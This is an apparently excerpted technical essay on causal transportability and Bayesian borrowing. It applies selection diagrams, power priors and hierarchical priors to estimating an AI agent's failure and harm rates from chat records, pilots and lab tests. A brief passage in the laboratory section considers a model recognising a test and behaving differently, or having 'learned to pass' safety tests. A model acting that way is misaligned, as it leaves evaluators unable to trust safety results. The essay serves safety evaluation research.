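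An analyst works out whether two variables are related, given others, by following the paths between them. A chain (A → B → C) or a common cause (A ← B → C) connects A and C until the analyst conditions on B, that is, compares only cases with the same value of B. With a common effect (A → B ← C), A and C are unrelated along this path until the analyst conditions on B or on something that B affects. Suppose a filter flags conversations either for a sensitive topic or for odd behaviour by the model. Among flagged conversations, a harmless topic makes odd behaviour more likely, even if the two are unrelated in general. If conditioning on a set of variables blocks every path between two others, the set d-separates them, and they are independent given that set in every model that fits the graph.

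### Marking where two settings differ

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) turn a causal diagram into a selection diagram by adding a square node, here called a marker, for each mechanism that might differ between two populations. An arrow runs from the marker to the variable that the mechanism sets. Leaving out a marker is again the strong claim, because the same mechanism must then set that variable in both populations. An analyst who marks every variable assumes that the populations have nothing in common, so no result carries over.

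Their definition of transportability assumes both ordinary records and experiments from the source, but only ordinary records from the target. A causal effect is transportable if these data and the diagram determine a single value for it in the target, whatever the unknown functions are.

The usual licence is a separation condition. Let $X$ be the variable to set, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ a set of recorded covariates that $X$ does not affect. Delete the arrows into $X$. If $X$ and $Z$ together block every path from the markers to $Y$, Pearl and Bareinboim call $Z$ S-admissible (S for selection), and

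$$P_T(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P_S(y \mid do(x), z)\,P_T(z).$$

The formula works because, once $X$ and $Z$ are known, learning which population a case came from does not help predict $Y$. If $Z$ is the kind of task, this is the same calculation that gave 66.5 failures per 100,000 for the invented agent. The diagram shows the condition that makes the calculation valid. It also shows that a marker pointing only at $X$ is harmless, since setting $X$ overrides whatever normally determines it.

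### One trial, two cities and three formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim's standard example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose the treatment cures 60% of younger people and 30% of older ones. Half the people in Los Angeles are younger, so the overall cure rate there is 45%. In New York, only 30% are younger. If the marker points only at age, age is S-admissible, and the analyst reweights by New York's age mix to estimate a cure rate of 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%.

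Now suppose that neither city recorded age, but both recorded language proficiency, which is correlated with age and has no effect on the treatment or the cure. If the cities have the same age mix and differ only in how proficiency relates to age, the marker points at proficiency. No open path leads from the marker to the cure, so the 45% carries over unadjusted. Reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. Suppose 80% of younger and 20% of older people in Los Angeles are highly proficient, compared with 40% and 10% in New York. The Los Angeles cure rate is then 54% among the highly proficient and 36% among the rest. Weighting these rates by New York's 25% and 75% gives 40.5%, which is lower than the correct 45%.

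If the cities differ in age as before, and proficiency relates to age in the same way in both, weighting by proficiency gives about 43% when the right answer is 39%. Without data on age, nobody can tell from the recorded distributions whether the cities differ in age or in how people acquire language skills, so choosing the right formula requires outside knowledge.

Prompt length could be this kind of proxy for task difficulty. Suppose long prompts go with hard tasks in chat. People may give an agent short prompts for equally hard tasks, because it can read the files itself. Weighting by prompt length would then treat the agent's tasks as easier than they are, and the estimated failure rate would be too low.

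The remaining case concerns a variable that the treatment affects. Suppose a drug works partly by lowering cholesterol, and the cities differ only in how people's cholesterol responds to it. The formula becomes

$$P_T(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P_S(y \mid do(x), z)\,P_T(z \mid x).$$

Suppose 10% of treated people with low cholesterol have a heart attack, against 30% of those with high cholesterol. If the drug produces low cholesterol in 80% of people who take it in Los Angeles, their heart attack rate is 14%. If it does so in only half of people who take it in New York, their rate is 20%. The New York calculation must use the share of people with low cholesterol among those who take the drug. If only 18% of all New Yorkers have low cholesterol, using that share instead would give 26.4%. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula also requires that no unrecorded factor affects both whether people take the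 drug and their cholesterol.

The number of tool calls in a task plays the same role as cholesterol, because giving a model tools changes that number. The simple weighting formula cannot use such a variable, but this formula can if the analyst knows how it is distributed when tools are switched on.

### When no formula exists

Some effects cannot be carried over at all. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives the smallest diagram where this happens, in which $X$ affects $Y$, an unrecorded variable affects both, and a marker points at $Y$.

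Their proof uses two models that can be retold with the same two cities. In each city, half the people have some unrecorded trait, and exactly those people choose the treatment. In Los Angeles, a person recovers if they have either the trait or the treatment but not both. Nobody there recovers when people choose for themselves, and half recover in a trial that treats everyone. In New York, records show that everybody recovers. Perhaps New Yorkers recover when they have both the trait and the treatment or neither, or perhaps they recover whatever happens. Both explanations fit all the data from both cities, including the trial. If someone treated every New Yorker, half would recover on the first explanation and all of them on the other. (The last lines of the published proof attach these two figures to the wrong models, but the conclusion is unaffected.)

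A larger trial in Los Angeles would not help, because no amount of additional source data can remove this kind of uncertainty (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*).

Bareinboim and Pearl also provide an algorithm that decides any case of this type. It splits the effect into factors, one for each group of variables linked by unrecorded common causes. It can take a factor from the source's experiments if the markers are separated from that factor, or from ordinary records in the target if those records alone determine it. If it can do neither, it stops and returns the part of the diagram that caused the failure, a structure called an s-hedge that generalises the example above. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that every formula the algorithm returns is correct and that no formula exists when it fails.

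This completeness result depends on the diagram being right. It also covers only conclusions that hold for every set of functions the diagram allows, so a further assumption, such as that a treatment has the same effect on everyone, can permit a transfer that the diagram alone does not. The result doesn't account for sample size either, so a correct formula may contain a term that we can estimate only poorly, or not at all, from the available data.

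### A diagram for chat and agent use

A developer wants to know how often harm will result if this model is deployed as an agent, which is $P_T(\text{harm} \mid do(\text{tools on}))$ in the notation above. One reasonable diagram has seven variables.

| Variable | Direct causes | Marker for chat versus agent use? |
|---|---|---|
| User: skill and attention | None in the diagram | Yes. Agents may attract different people |
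| Task: the request and the permissions that come with it | User | Yes. People delegate different work |
| Tool access | None, because the product sets it | Yes. Off in chat, on in agent use |
| Environment: the files, web pages and systems involved | Task, tool access | Yes. An agent may meet live systems |
| Model action: the step proposed or taken | Task, tool access, environment | No, because it is the same model |
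| Human review: whether a person stops the step | User, model action | Yes. A chat user has to carry out the step personally |
| Harm | Model action, human review, environment | No, provided that these three causes capture every difference |

The running example counts failures at the model action, so an unrequested irreversible step counts even if someone stops it. Harm also depends on review, so it can differ between chat and agent use much more than the failure rate does. Suppose the model proposes such a step in 200 of every 100,000 credential tasks in chat, and people decline to carry out 95% of them. That leaves 10 harmful tasks. If the agent attempts such a step in 400 of every 100,000 tasks and reviewers stop 75% of them, 100 harmful tasks remain, which is ten times as many as in chat even though the model's failure rate only doubled.

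Writing $t$, $e$, $a$, $r$ and $h$ for task, environment, action, review and harm, the diagram gives

$$P_T(h \mid do(\text{on})) = \sum_{t,e,a,r} P_T(t)\,P_T(e \mid t)\,P(a \mid t, e, do(\text{on}))\,P_T(r \mid t, a)\,P(h \mid a, r, e).$$

The terms with a subscript $T$ have markers and must come from agent use. The other two have no markers, so they can come from any setting where they were observed. The environment plays the same role as cholesterol in the drug example: tool access affects it, so its weights come from tasks with tools on. The user doesn't appear in the formula because users affect the result through the tasks they bring and the care they take in review, and the formula already includes target measurements of both. Pearl and Bareinboim consider it a main benefit of such formulas that an investigator can see from them what doesn't need to be measured.

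Under their formal definition, the analyst has all ordinary records from the target, which would make this query easy. Every agent task has tools on, so once the agent is in use, anyone who records the harm can count it directly. The formula is useful before release, when a developer may know from a small pilot which tasks and environments to expect but has seen too few outcomes to estimate the harm.

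The diagram also simplifies in ways that could matter. An agent's action changes its environment, which affects its next action. A causal graph can't contain loops, so a full version would need a new copy of these variables for every step. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that past conversations can't reveal the process that will produce later inputs, because those inputs may depend on the model's responses, the interface and the user's workflow. Bareinboim and Pearl's theory also assumes that the same variables have the same direct causes in both settings. A chat task with one reply and an agent task with 200 steps don't fit this assumption well unless the analyst summarises each as a single action. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) is an attempt to extend the theory beyond this case by relating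 different causal models to each other.

### A missing term is different from a blocked one

The marker on tool access does not block the transfer, because the query sets tool access, and no marker points at the model's action. Under the graph, the developer may therefore take $P(a \mid t, e, do(\text{on}))$ from the source. But if no chat had working tools, the chat record contains no observations of what the model does with them, so there is no estimate to transfer. Jalaldoust and colleagues handle this issue as a separate assumption, positivity, which requires every combination of values to have some chance of occurring. Positivity is the overlap condition applied to the whole set of variables, and a constant value of tool access violates it.

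A marker on harm causes a different problem. Suppose agents act on company systems where deleted files can't be recovered, chat users mostly work on laptops with backups, and nobody records which systems have backups. The same action, with the same review and recorded environment, then does more harm in agent use. The path runs directly from the marker to the outcome, so no recorded covariate can block it. Even a chat record that included every possible action would give the wrong $P(h \mid a, r, e)$ for agents.

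An experiment can supply a missing observation if it is run where the same mechanism applies. An unrecorded difference that affects harm instead requires outcome data from the target, or a new covariate that explains the difference. For example, if the developer starts recording whether systems have backups, the marker moves from harm to backups. Transport then becomes possible again, provided that backups account for the whole difference and the source includes some systems without them.

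The diagram also shows assumptions of simple reweighting that do not appear in the formula for the weights. Weighting chat failures by kind of task assumes that $P(a \mid t, do(\text{on}))$ equals $P(a \mid t, do(\text{off}))$, which deletes the arrow from tool access to the model's action. It also assumes that the environments within each kind of task either do not differ or do not matter. If the outcome is harm rather than the model's action, it further assumes that review is unchanged.

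### The laboratory as a third source

A laboratory experiment can provide data that chat records lack. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) tested two models with and without tools in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios, using the same prompts and rules. Neither model broke a rule in text alone, but violation rates were as high as 85% with tools. Because the experimenter sets tool access and holds the prompt fixed, the comparison estimates the effect of $do(\text{on})$ in that laboratory.

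Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, explains how to combine studies that differ from the target. The analyst draws a selection diagram for each study, marking where it differs from the target, then splits the query into parts and takes each part from a study whose marked differences do not affect it. Pearl contrasts this with ordinary meta-analysis, which averages whole studies, "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". Pearl and Bareinboim note that several studies can together determine an effect that none determines alone.

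For the agent query, the work could be divided as follows.

| Piece of the formula | Possible source |
|---|---|
| Which tasks people give the agent | Agent pilot or early users |
| What files, pages and systems those tasks involve | Agent pilot |
| What the model does with tools on | Laboratory |
| How often a person stops a given action | Agent pilot or trials with reviewers |
| How often an unstopped action does harm | Laboratory copies of real systems, or incident records |

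The chat record is not in this table. The analyst could use it to estimate the model's action if they could justify deleting the arrow from tool access to that action. Otherwise the record covers only how the model behaves without tools, and it is useful only with a further assumption about how that relates to its behaviour with tools.

The diagram also needs markers for the laboratory. One points at the task, because researchers write the tasks, and another points at the environment, because the bank account or database is a copy. Neither invalidates the formula above, as long as the laboratory covers the kinds of task and environment that the agent will meet, because the pilot supplies their distributions. A marker on the model's action is much more serious. It is needed if the model might recognise a test and behave differently, or if developers have trained it on similar tests. *What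 AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three conditions for inferring deployment behaviour from a safety test: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent deployment, and passing must reflect a real safety property rather than "having learned to pass". In a selection diagram, unrepresentative inputs would appear as a marker on the task and learning to pass as a marker on the action, but sample size would not appear.

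Even without that marker, an analyst can easily take the wrong quantity from the laboratory. Suppose researchers write unusually hard credential tasks, on which the model fails 3,000 times per 100,000 with tools off and 6,000 times with tools on. The chat rate for credential tasks is 200. If rates for the agent's other tasks stay as in chat, there are three tempting calculations:

| What the analyst carries over | Agent's credential failures per 100,000 | Agent's overall failures per 100,000 |
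|---|---|---|
| The laboratory rate, 6,000 | 6,000 | 1,806.5 |
| The increase, 3,000 | 3,200 | 966.5 |
| The ratio, 2 | 400 | 126.5 |

The diagram doesn't justify any of these as they stand. It permits carrying over the laboratory's rate at each level of task difficulty, reweighted to the agent's mix of difficulties. This requires the laboratory to include both easy and hard tasks and to record the difficulty of each. Carrying over the increase or the ratio requires an extra assumption about the shape of the effect, which may be reasonable but should be supported by evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, and Yu's violation rates come from two models in one simulated environment.

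Past releases can provide that evidence. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) argues that an offline evaluation can replace an experiment on real users only if its measured effects have predicted real effects for comparable changes. If that relationship is weak, measuring the evaluation more precisely doesn't help. In the paper's example, which uses data from the website Upworthy, the evaluation was precise but predicted the real outcome poorly, and the paper's decision rule approved no changes. A developer releasing its first agent has no comparable past changes to learn from.

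Another option is to run a small audit in the target setting. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a framework for calibrating automatic scores against trusted labels, suggests using about 50 to 200 labels to test whether the calibration holds on average for a new system. This is practical for checking average quality, but it could not check a claim about rare failures. At a failure rate of 200 per 100,000, 200 graded tasks would contain 0.4 failures on average.

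*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) randomises interventions at points within an agent's trajectory and shows that each one's effect can then be estimated without modelling how agent and environment respond to each other. With this method, an analyst does not have to draw a copy of the diagram for every step. The method assumes that one trajectory does not affect another, which would fail if several agents worked on the same files. The estimates describe the setting where the interventions were randomised, so an analyst would still need markers to carry them to another setting.

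### Bounds when a piece is missing

If a query is not transportable, the data may still limit the answer to a range. Jalaldoust and colleagues call this partial transportability. They look for the highest failure rate in the target among all causal models that reproduce the source data and are consistent with the selection diagram.

The search is feasible because a variable with a few possible values can respond to its causes in only a few ways. If a task either fails or doesn't, and tools are either on or off, there are four types of task: those that always fail, those that never do, those that fail only with tools and those that fail only without them. The unknown mechanism can then be described by the share of tasks of each type. The analyst looks for the shares that make the target's failure rate as high as possible while still reproducing the data from each source and keeping mechanisms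 without a marker the same across settings. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this upper bound is tight, meaning that some model compatible with all the data and assumptions reaches it. For larger problems, they replace the shares with neural networks and search for the worst case by gradient descent.

One of their simulations compares simple classifiers, each a fixed rule written in advance, in two source settings. One classifier had error rates of 1% and 4% in the two sources, but relied on a variable whose mechanism had a marker. In the worst target setting the assumptions allowed, its error rate was about 90%. Another classifier had source error rates of 3% and 5%, and a worst-case error rate of about 5%. By analogy, the model with the lowest failure rate in chat is not necessarily the safest choice for an agent.

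*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) gives a similar algorithm for cases where each source has run only some of the relevant experiments. The algorithm splits the query into pieces, takes each piece from a source that determines it, and returns bounds when a piece is missing. Park and Lee's revised and extended version uses the bounds to choose which actions to test in the target. There is no need to test an action whose highest possible success rate is below another action's lowest. A developer could rule out a permission setting for an agent in the same way, if the bounds were narrow enough.

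*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an AI system's own choices can also be bounded, for systems that act as if they used an internal model of the world to maximise some measure of success. In its example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work on its current patients, 40% of whom have good blood pressure. Someone then gives every patient a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. Two internal models fit all of the system's past behaviour, but after this change one would favour treatment 1 by 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale of success, and the other would favour treatment 0 by 0.4.

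For this example, their formulas limit treatment 1's advantage to between −0.4 and 0.8. The width of that range, 1.2, is twice the share of past patients who lacked the new condition. If the new condition is tool access and no past case had it, the width is 2, the full range from −1 to 1. Past behaviour would then be consistent with either choice. These results assume that the system is competent and chooses optimally by its own standards. A model that makes mistakes could be even harder to predict.

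### The objection that nobody knows the true graph

The diagram for chat and agent use is one person's judgement, and another analyst might add an arrow from the user to the environment or a marker on harm. Data can contradict some diagrams, because each one implies that certain variables are independent. But more than one diagram may fit the same data, as the example of age and language proficiency showed. A developer could also leave out an inconvenient marker and present the result as a theorem.

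Pearl and Bareinboim reply that every method of generalising makes such assumptions, and that a diagram makes them visible. They observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption invites criticism. *From More to Better* (2026), which discusses experiments by companies that use AI, also calls for stating and scrutinising assumptions about transportability. For chat and agent use, this reply seems right but limited. A reader of a safety case can more easily object to a missing arrow from tool access to the model's action than to a weight of 15 on credential tasks, and can propose an experiment to test whether the arrow belongs there.

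An assumption can be visible in a diagram and still be false. Analysts can guard against this by drawing every diagram that informed critics find plausible and checking whether the conclusions agree. Where they differ, the diagrams show which measurement would settle the matter. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) presents a Bayesian method that can also help somewhat, by searching for S-admissible covariates without a known graph. But any method that learns from outcomes will have little data on rare failures. If the true agent failure rate on credential tasks is either 200 or 400 per 100,000, a pilot with 1,000 such tasks would produce about two failures or about four, which is too small a difference to show whether a marker belongs on the model's action.

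These methods have also had little practical use in AI research. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly not adopted them, even though they often want to know whether a result will hold in new deployment conditions. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) demonstrates them on an experiment about AI assistance in finding software defects, but the people were simulated and the researchers chose the causal effect. Such a test can show that the formulas work when the diagram is right, but it can't show how often people draw the right diagram.

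A marker also shows only that a mechanism might differ, not by how much, so the theory allows for a difference of any size. Suppose the model behaves almost identically with and without tools. An analyst who can't rule out a slight change must still mark the model's action, and the result then can't be transferred, just as it couldn't be if the chat data came from an unrelated model.

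## Bayesian borrowing between settings

Bayesian borrowing requires the analyst to assume a likely size for the difference between chat and agent use, which a causal diagram does not specify. The smaller the assumed difference, the more weight the chat evidence gets when it is combined with direct agent tests.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the new data arrive. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the likelihood, the probability of the new data at each possible value of the quantity. The result is the posterior distribution. When an analyst borrows between settings, the prior comes from the source setting and the new data from the target setting.

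Suppose the developer in the running example pilots the agent on 1,000 tasks, in the mix that agents will receive, and finds two failures. The pilot gives a failure rate of 200 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 24 to 560. The developer wants to use the million chat tasks to narrow that interval.

### Discounting the chat record

The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power $a$ between 0 and 1:

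$$\pi(r \mid D_S, a) \;\propto\; L(r \mid D_S)^{a}\;\pi_0(r).$$

Here $r$ is the failure rate, $D_S$ is the source data and $\pi_0$ is a vague initial prior. The discount factor $a$ ranges from 0, which ignores the source data, to 1, which counts every source observation in full. A fixed $a$ makes $n_S$ source observations worth $a\,n_S$ new ones, as Alt, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in their paper on *hdbayes*, a software package for borrowing from historical data.

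For counts of failures, the power multiplies both the failures and the tasks by $a$. If $\pi_0$ is very vague, the estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{y_T + a\,y_S}{n_T + a\,n_S},$$

where $y$ counts failures, $n$ counts tasks, and the subscripts mark source and target. With 98 failures in the million chat tasks and 2 in the pilot's 1,000, the estimates are as follows.

| Discount factor | Chat tasks counted | Estimate from the raw chat record, per 100,000 | Estimate from the reweighted record, per 100,000 |
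|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no borrowing) | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 105 | 191 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 27 | 144 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 12 | 83 |
| 1 (full pooling) | 1,000,000 | 10 | 68 |

Even with a discount factor of 0.01, the million chat tasks count as 10,000, ten times as many as the pilot. The 95% interval for the raw record is then about 6 to 65 per 100,000, which just excludes 66.5, the rate the agent would have if it behaved exactly as in chat.

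Much of this error comes from the raw record's mix of tasks, which importance weighting can correct before any borrowing. The reweighted record gives a rate of 66.5 failures per 100,000 tasks and is about as precise as 72,000 direct agent tasks, which would contain about 48 failures. The last column of the table discounts these counts instead of the raw ones. Its estimates fall much more slowly because the reweighted record has a smaller effective sample size and a failure rate closer to the pilot's.

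A fixed discount factor $a$ stays the same however much the old and new data conflict. At $a = 0.01$, the raw chat rate gets ten elevenths of the weight whether the pilot contains two failures or twenty. Alt and colleagues recommend trying several values to check how sensitive the result is. They also describe the normalized power prior, which treats $a$ as unknown and gives it a prior, so that the new data can lower it. The pilot is too small for this to help much. Its result is only about three times as probable at $a = 0.001$ as with full pooling, so the estimate would still depend heavily on the prior the analyst chose for $a$.

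### Treating settings as members of a family

A hierarchical model describes the difference between settings directly. Let $\theta_i$ be the true log failure rate in setting $i$, and let $y_i$ now be its estimate, with standard error $s_i$. The model has two levels:

$$y_i \sim \text{Normal}(\theta_i,\, s_i^2), \qquad \theta_i \sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\, \tau^2).$$

The first level covers chance variation in the data. The second treats the settings' true log rates as draws from a common distribution with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, which measures how much settings differ. If $\tau$ is zero, all settings have the same rate and the analyst can pool them. If $\tau$ is very large, one setting provides almost no information about another. Logs are convenient because a difference between two log rates corresponds to a ratio of the rates. At $\tau = 1$, a setting one standard deviation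 above the centre has a failure rate about 2.7 times that of a setting at the centre.

Analysts can use this model to turn old studies into a prior for a new one. The meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior is the distribution that the old data imply for the new setting's parameter:

$$p_{\text{MAP}}(\theta_T) = p(\theta_T \mid y_1, \ldots, y_J).$$

*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that used such a prior to test a drug for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials had given placebo to more than 500 patients. After allowing for differences between trials, the prior carried as much information as data from 43 patients. The researchers could therefore assign 24 new patients to the drug and only 6 to placebo.

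When $\tau$ has its own prior, old data that conflict with the new data have less influence on the new estimate under a MAP prior, because a wide gap between the two is evidence that $\tau$ is large. Weber and colleagues write that MAP priors typically have heavy tails, and that new data essentially replace the prior when they strongly contradict it.

### What one source setting is worth

The developer has one source setting rather than eight, a case that Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, work out in full. They give $\mu$ a flat prior, so that only the data locate the centre. The source estimate $y_S$ differs from the source's true value by an error with variance $s^2$, and that true value differs from $\mu$ by a draw with variance $\tau^2$. Given $y_S$ and $\tau$, the centre $\mu$ is therefore normal with mean $y_S$ and variance $s^2 +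 \tau^2$. The target's true value differs from $\mu$ by another draw with variance $\tau^2$, so

$$\theta_T \mid y_S, \tau \;\sim\; \text{Normal}\big(y_S,\; s^2 + 2\tau^2\big).$$

More source data reduce $s^2$ but leave $2\tau^2$ unchanged. In the example, the reweighted chat rate of 66.5 per 100,000 has a standard error of 9.6, so on the log scale $s$ is about 9.6/66.5 = 0.144 and $s^2$ is about 0.021. At $\tau = 1$, the variance is 2.021, and the 95% interval extends a factor of $e^{1.96\sqrt{2.021}}$, or about 16, either way, from about 4 to 1,080 per 100,000. With unlimited chat data, it would still run from about 4 to 1,060.

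An estimate of a log rate from $k$ observed failures has a variance of roughly $1/k$. The variance of 2.021 at $\tau = 1$ therefore means that a million chat tasks provide about as much information about the agent failure rate as half an observed agent failure.

| Assumed $\tau$ | 95% factor either way | 95% range for the agent from chat alone, per 100,000 | Chat record's worth in observed agent failures | Estimate after the pilot, per 100,000 |
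|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 45 to 99 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 31 to 141 | 7 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 16 to 274 | 2 | 117 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 to 1,080 | 0.5 | 161 |

The last column averages the two log rates, weighting each by its precision. It relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for a pilot with two failures.

In a medical example from Röver and Friede, even a large trial lost most of its value in this way. The TOPCAT trial tested a heart failure drug on 3,445 patients, and a later trial, SPIRIT-HF, is testing the same drug. When Röver and Friede gave $\tau$ a prior concentrated below 0.5, TOPCAT was worth only 399 patients, or 12% of its real size. TOPCAT's 95% interval for the hazard ratio (the rate of bad outcomes on the drug divided by the rate without it) was 0.77 to 1.04, but the predicted interval for SPIRIT-HF was 0.41 to 1.95. Most of the uncertainty in the prediction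 came from not knowing how similar the two trials are.

They also show that, for a fixed $\tau$, the MAP prior equals a power prior with

$$a = \left(1 + \frac{2\tau^2}{s^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

For the reweighted chat record, $\tau = 1$ gives a discount factor of about 0.01, and $\tau = 0.5$ gives about 0.04. This formula lets an analyst choose $a$ from a judgement about ratios of failure rates, which is easier to discuss than a discount factor. But the equivalence holds for normal distributions and can mislead when failures are rare. Discounting the counts themselves to 1% leaves about half a failure in 740 tasks. A prior based on those counts puts only 2.5% probability on failure rates above about 340 per 100,000, while the log-scale prior puts 2.5% above 1,080 per 100,000. Discounting the counts therefore makes it look much less likely that the agent is far worse than chat.

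### Why the two settings cannot reveal the spread

Everything in that table depends on $\tau$, and the chat record contains no information about it. Röver and Friede point out that with a flat prior on $\mu$, a single study leaves the distribution of $\tau$ unchanged. Data on where one setting lies can't show how far apart settings tend to be.

The pilot adds only one observed difference, which is very weak evidence about the standard deviation $\tau$. The pilot's log rate exceeds the reweighted chat rate by 1.1. Chance variation in the two estimates alone would give this difference a standard deviation of about 0.72, so at the 95% confidence level the data are compatible with a $\tau$ of zero. They are also compatible with a $\tau$ of about 25, which would allow failure rates to differ by a factor of billions. A larger pilot would estimate the difference between this agent and this chat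 product more precisely, but it would still supply only one difference.

Röver and Friede therefore require a proper, informative prior for $\tau$, and they usually choose a half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. With a scale of 0.5, its median is 0.34 and the chance that $\tau$ exceeds 1 is about 5%. They consider this reasonably conservative for hazard ratios. An analyst can support the choice with the spread seen in past groups of similar trials.

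One example of the prior in use is a study of a drug for Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease, in which observational data on 70 patients supplemented a randomised trial of 20. With a half-normal scale of 0.5, the observational data provided as much information as 26 patients, and borrowing made the trial's interval 33% narrower. The MAP prior's 95% range depended heavily on the scale, extending a factor of 3.1 either way at a scale of 0.25, 5.6 at 0.5 and 24 at 1.

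Changing the type of distribution had less effect in the middle but a large effect in the tails. With the same median for $\tau$, a half-Cauchy prior, which allows occasional enormous values, widened the factor from 5.6 to about 130, though the source was still worth 23 patients instead of 26. A medical researcher who wants an average effect may be able to ignore the wider tails, but a developer who wants an upper limit on a failure rate can't, because the limit depends on them. The developer also lacks decades of comparable trials from which to choose a scale.

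### Adding a vague alternative

A robust mixture prior allows explicitly for the possibility that the source is irrelevant:

$$\pi(\theta_T) = w\,\pi_{\text{ext}}(\theta_T) + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{robust}}(\theta_T).$$

The component $\pi_{\text{ext}}$ comes from the external data, usually as a MAP prior, and $\pi_{\text{robust}}$ is much vaguer. The weight $w$ is the prior probability that the external data are relevant. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, study the version with one external study. After new data $y$ arrive, Bayes' theorem changes the weight to a new value $\tilde w$. In terms of odds, the change is

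$$\frac{\tilde w}{1-\tilde w} = \frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{m_{\text{ext}}(y)}{m_{\text{robust}}(y)},$$

where each $m(y)$ is the probability density of the new data under that component. If the new data are much less probable under $\pi_{\text{ext}}$, its weight falls and borrowing largely stops.

In the example, suppose that under one component the agent fails at the reweighted chat rate, while the other component has the same centre but a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale. If both start with a weight of 50%, the pilot raises the weight on the chat component to only 51%. The two components give estimates of about 70 and 177 failures per 100,000 tasks, and the pilot provides too little evidence to choose between them. If the pilot had found 20 failures in 10,000 tasks, the same rate from ten times the data, the weight on the chat component would fall to about 0.2%. The mixture can therefore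 protect a developer from a misleading chat record, but only after enough agent failures to show that the agent's rate differs from the chat rate.

Making the vague component vaguer can weaken this protection. With a standard deviation of 100 instead of 2, the original pilot would raise the weight on chat to about 98%, because the vague component spreads its probability over so many absurd failure rates that it leaves very little for the observed one. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox.

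In a hypothetical trial in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2026) found that an almost infinitely wide vague component kept the weight on the old data near 100%, however strongly the new data conflicted with it. They recommend choosing the weight and the width together. An initial weight of 50% on chat is hard to interpret without knowing how wide the vague component is. In the example, an analyst who widened that component from 2 to 100 would have to lower the initial weight from 50% to about 2% to get roughly the same result.

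The usual compromise is a vague component with about as much information as one observation. Weru and colleagues find that the location of this component can strongly affect the errors of the analysis. They also warn that a posterior with two separate peaks signals unresolved conflict, and its mean may lie between the peaks at a value that neither component supports.

### Whether chat and agent use are exchangeable

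The hierarchical model assumes that settings are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the analyst's beliefs before seeing the failure data. Exchangeable settings can have very different failure rates, as long as the analyst has no prior reason to expect a particular one to be worse. Weber and colleagues advise checking that this assumption is plausible by examining each source trial's patients and treatments before borrowing.

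Chat and agent use don't meet this condition very well. Most people would expect more failures from a model that can act than from the same model in chat, and Yu's experiment with and without tools supports that expectation. But the formula above is symmetric, so it gives the agent an equal chance of being safer or less safe than the reweighted chat record. Increasing $\tau$ would give more probability to a much worse agent, but also to an extremely safe one.

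A better model includes the expected direction of the difference between settings. Röver and Friede show that their two-setting model is equivalent to one in which the source equals the target plus an unknown bias with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$. An analyst can give that bias a nonzero mean. If tools doubled the failure rate on average, the prior's centre would move from 66.5 to 133 per 100,000, with the same spread. The settings then need to be exchangeable only after this adjustment. The adjustment needs its own evidence, for instance from experiments that switch tools on and off.

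### Learning the spread from intermediate settings

Chat with web search, coding help, and agents that ask before each action are examples of products that fall between plain chat and an unsupervised agent. A developer with failure records for several such products could estimate $\tau$ instead of assuming it, provided the records use the same definition of failure and are corrected for task mix.

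With $J$ source settings and precise rates for each, the predictive variance for a new one is

$$\tau^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{J}\right).$$

This variance is $2\tau^2$ for one source, as before, and approaches $\tau^2$ as sources are added. At $\tau = 1$, the 95% factor falls from 16 with one source to 8.6 with five, and it can never fall below about 7. Additional sources help more by improving the estimate of $\tau$. If each setting's rate is known precisely, the 95% interval for $\tau$ runs from 0.45 to 32 times its estimate with two settings, 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and 0.7 to 1.7 times with twelve.

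These calculations again assume exchangeability, but the intermediate products are ordered by autonomy. If failure rates rise with autonomy, a common distribution would underestimate the rate for the unsupervised agent, which lies beyond the end of the series. The analyst could fit a trend instead. Suppose four equally spaced settings scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in log rate. The forecast for the next step has a variance of $2.5\,\sigma^2$, so even with $\sigma = 0.5$ the 95% prediction interval extends a factor of about 4.7 above and below the forecast rate. This interval assumes that the line continues, and the four points can't show whether removing the last human check causes a jump.

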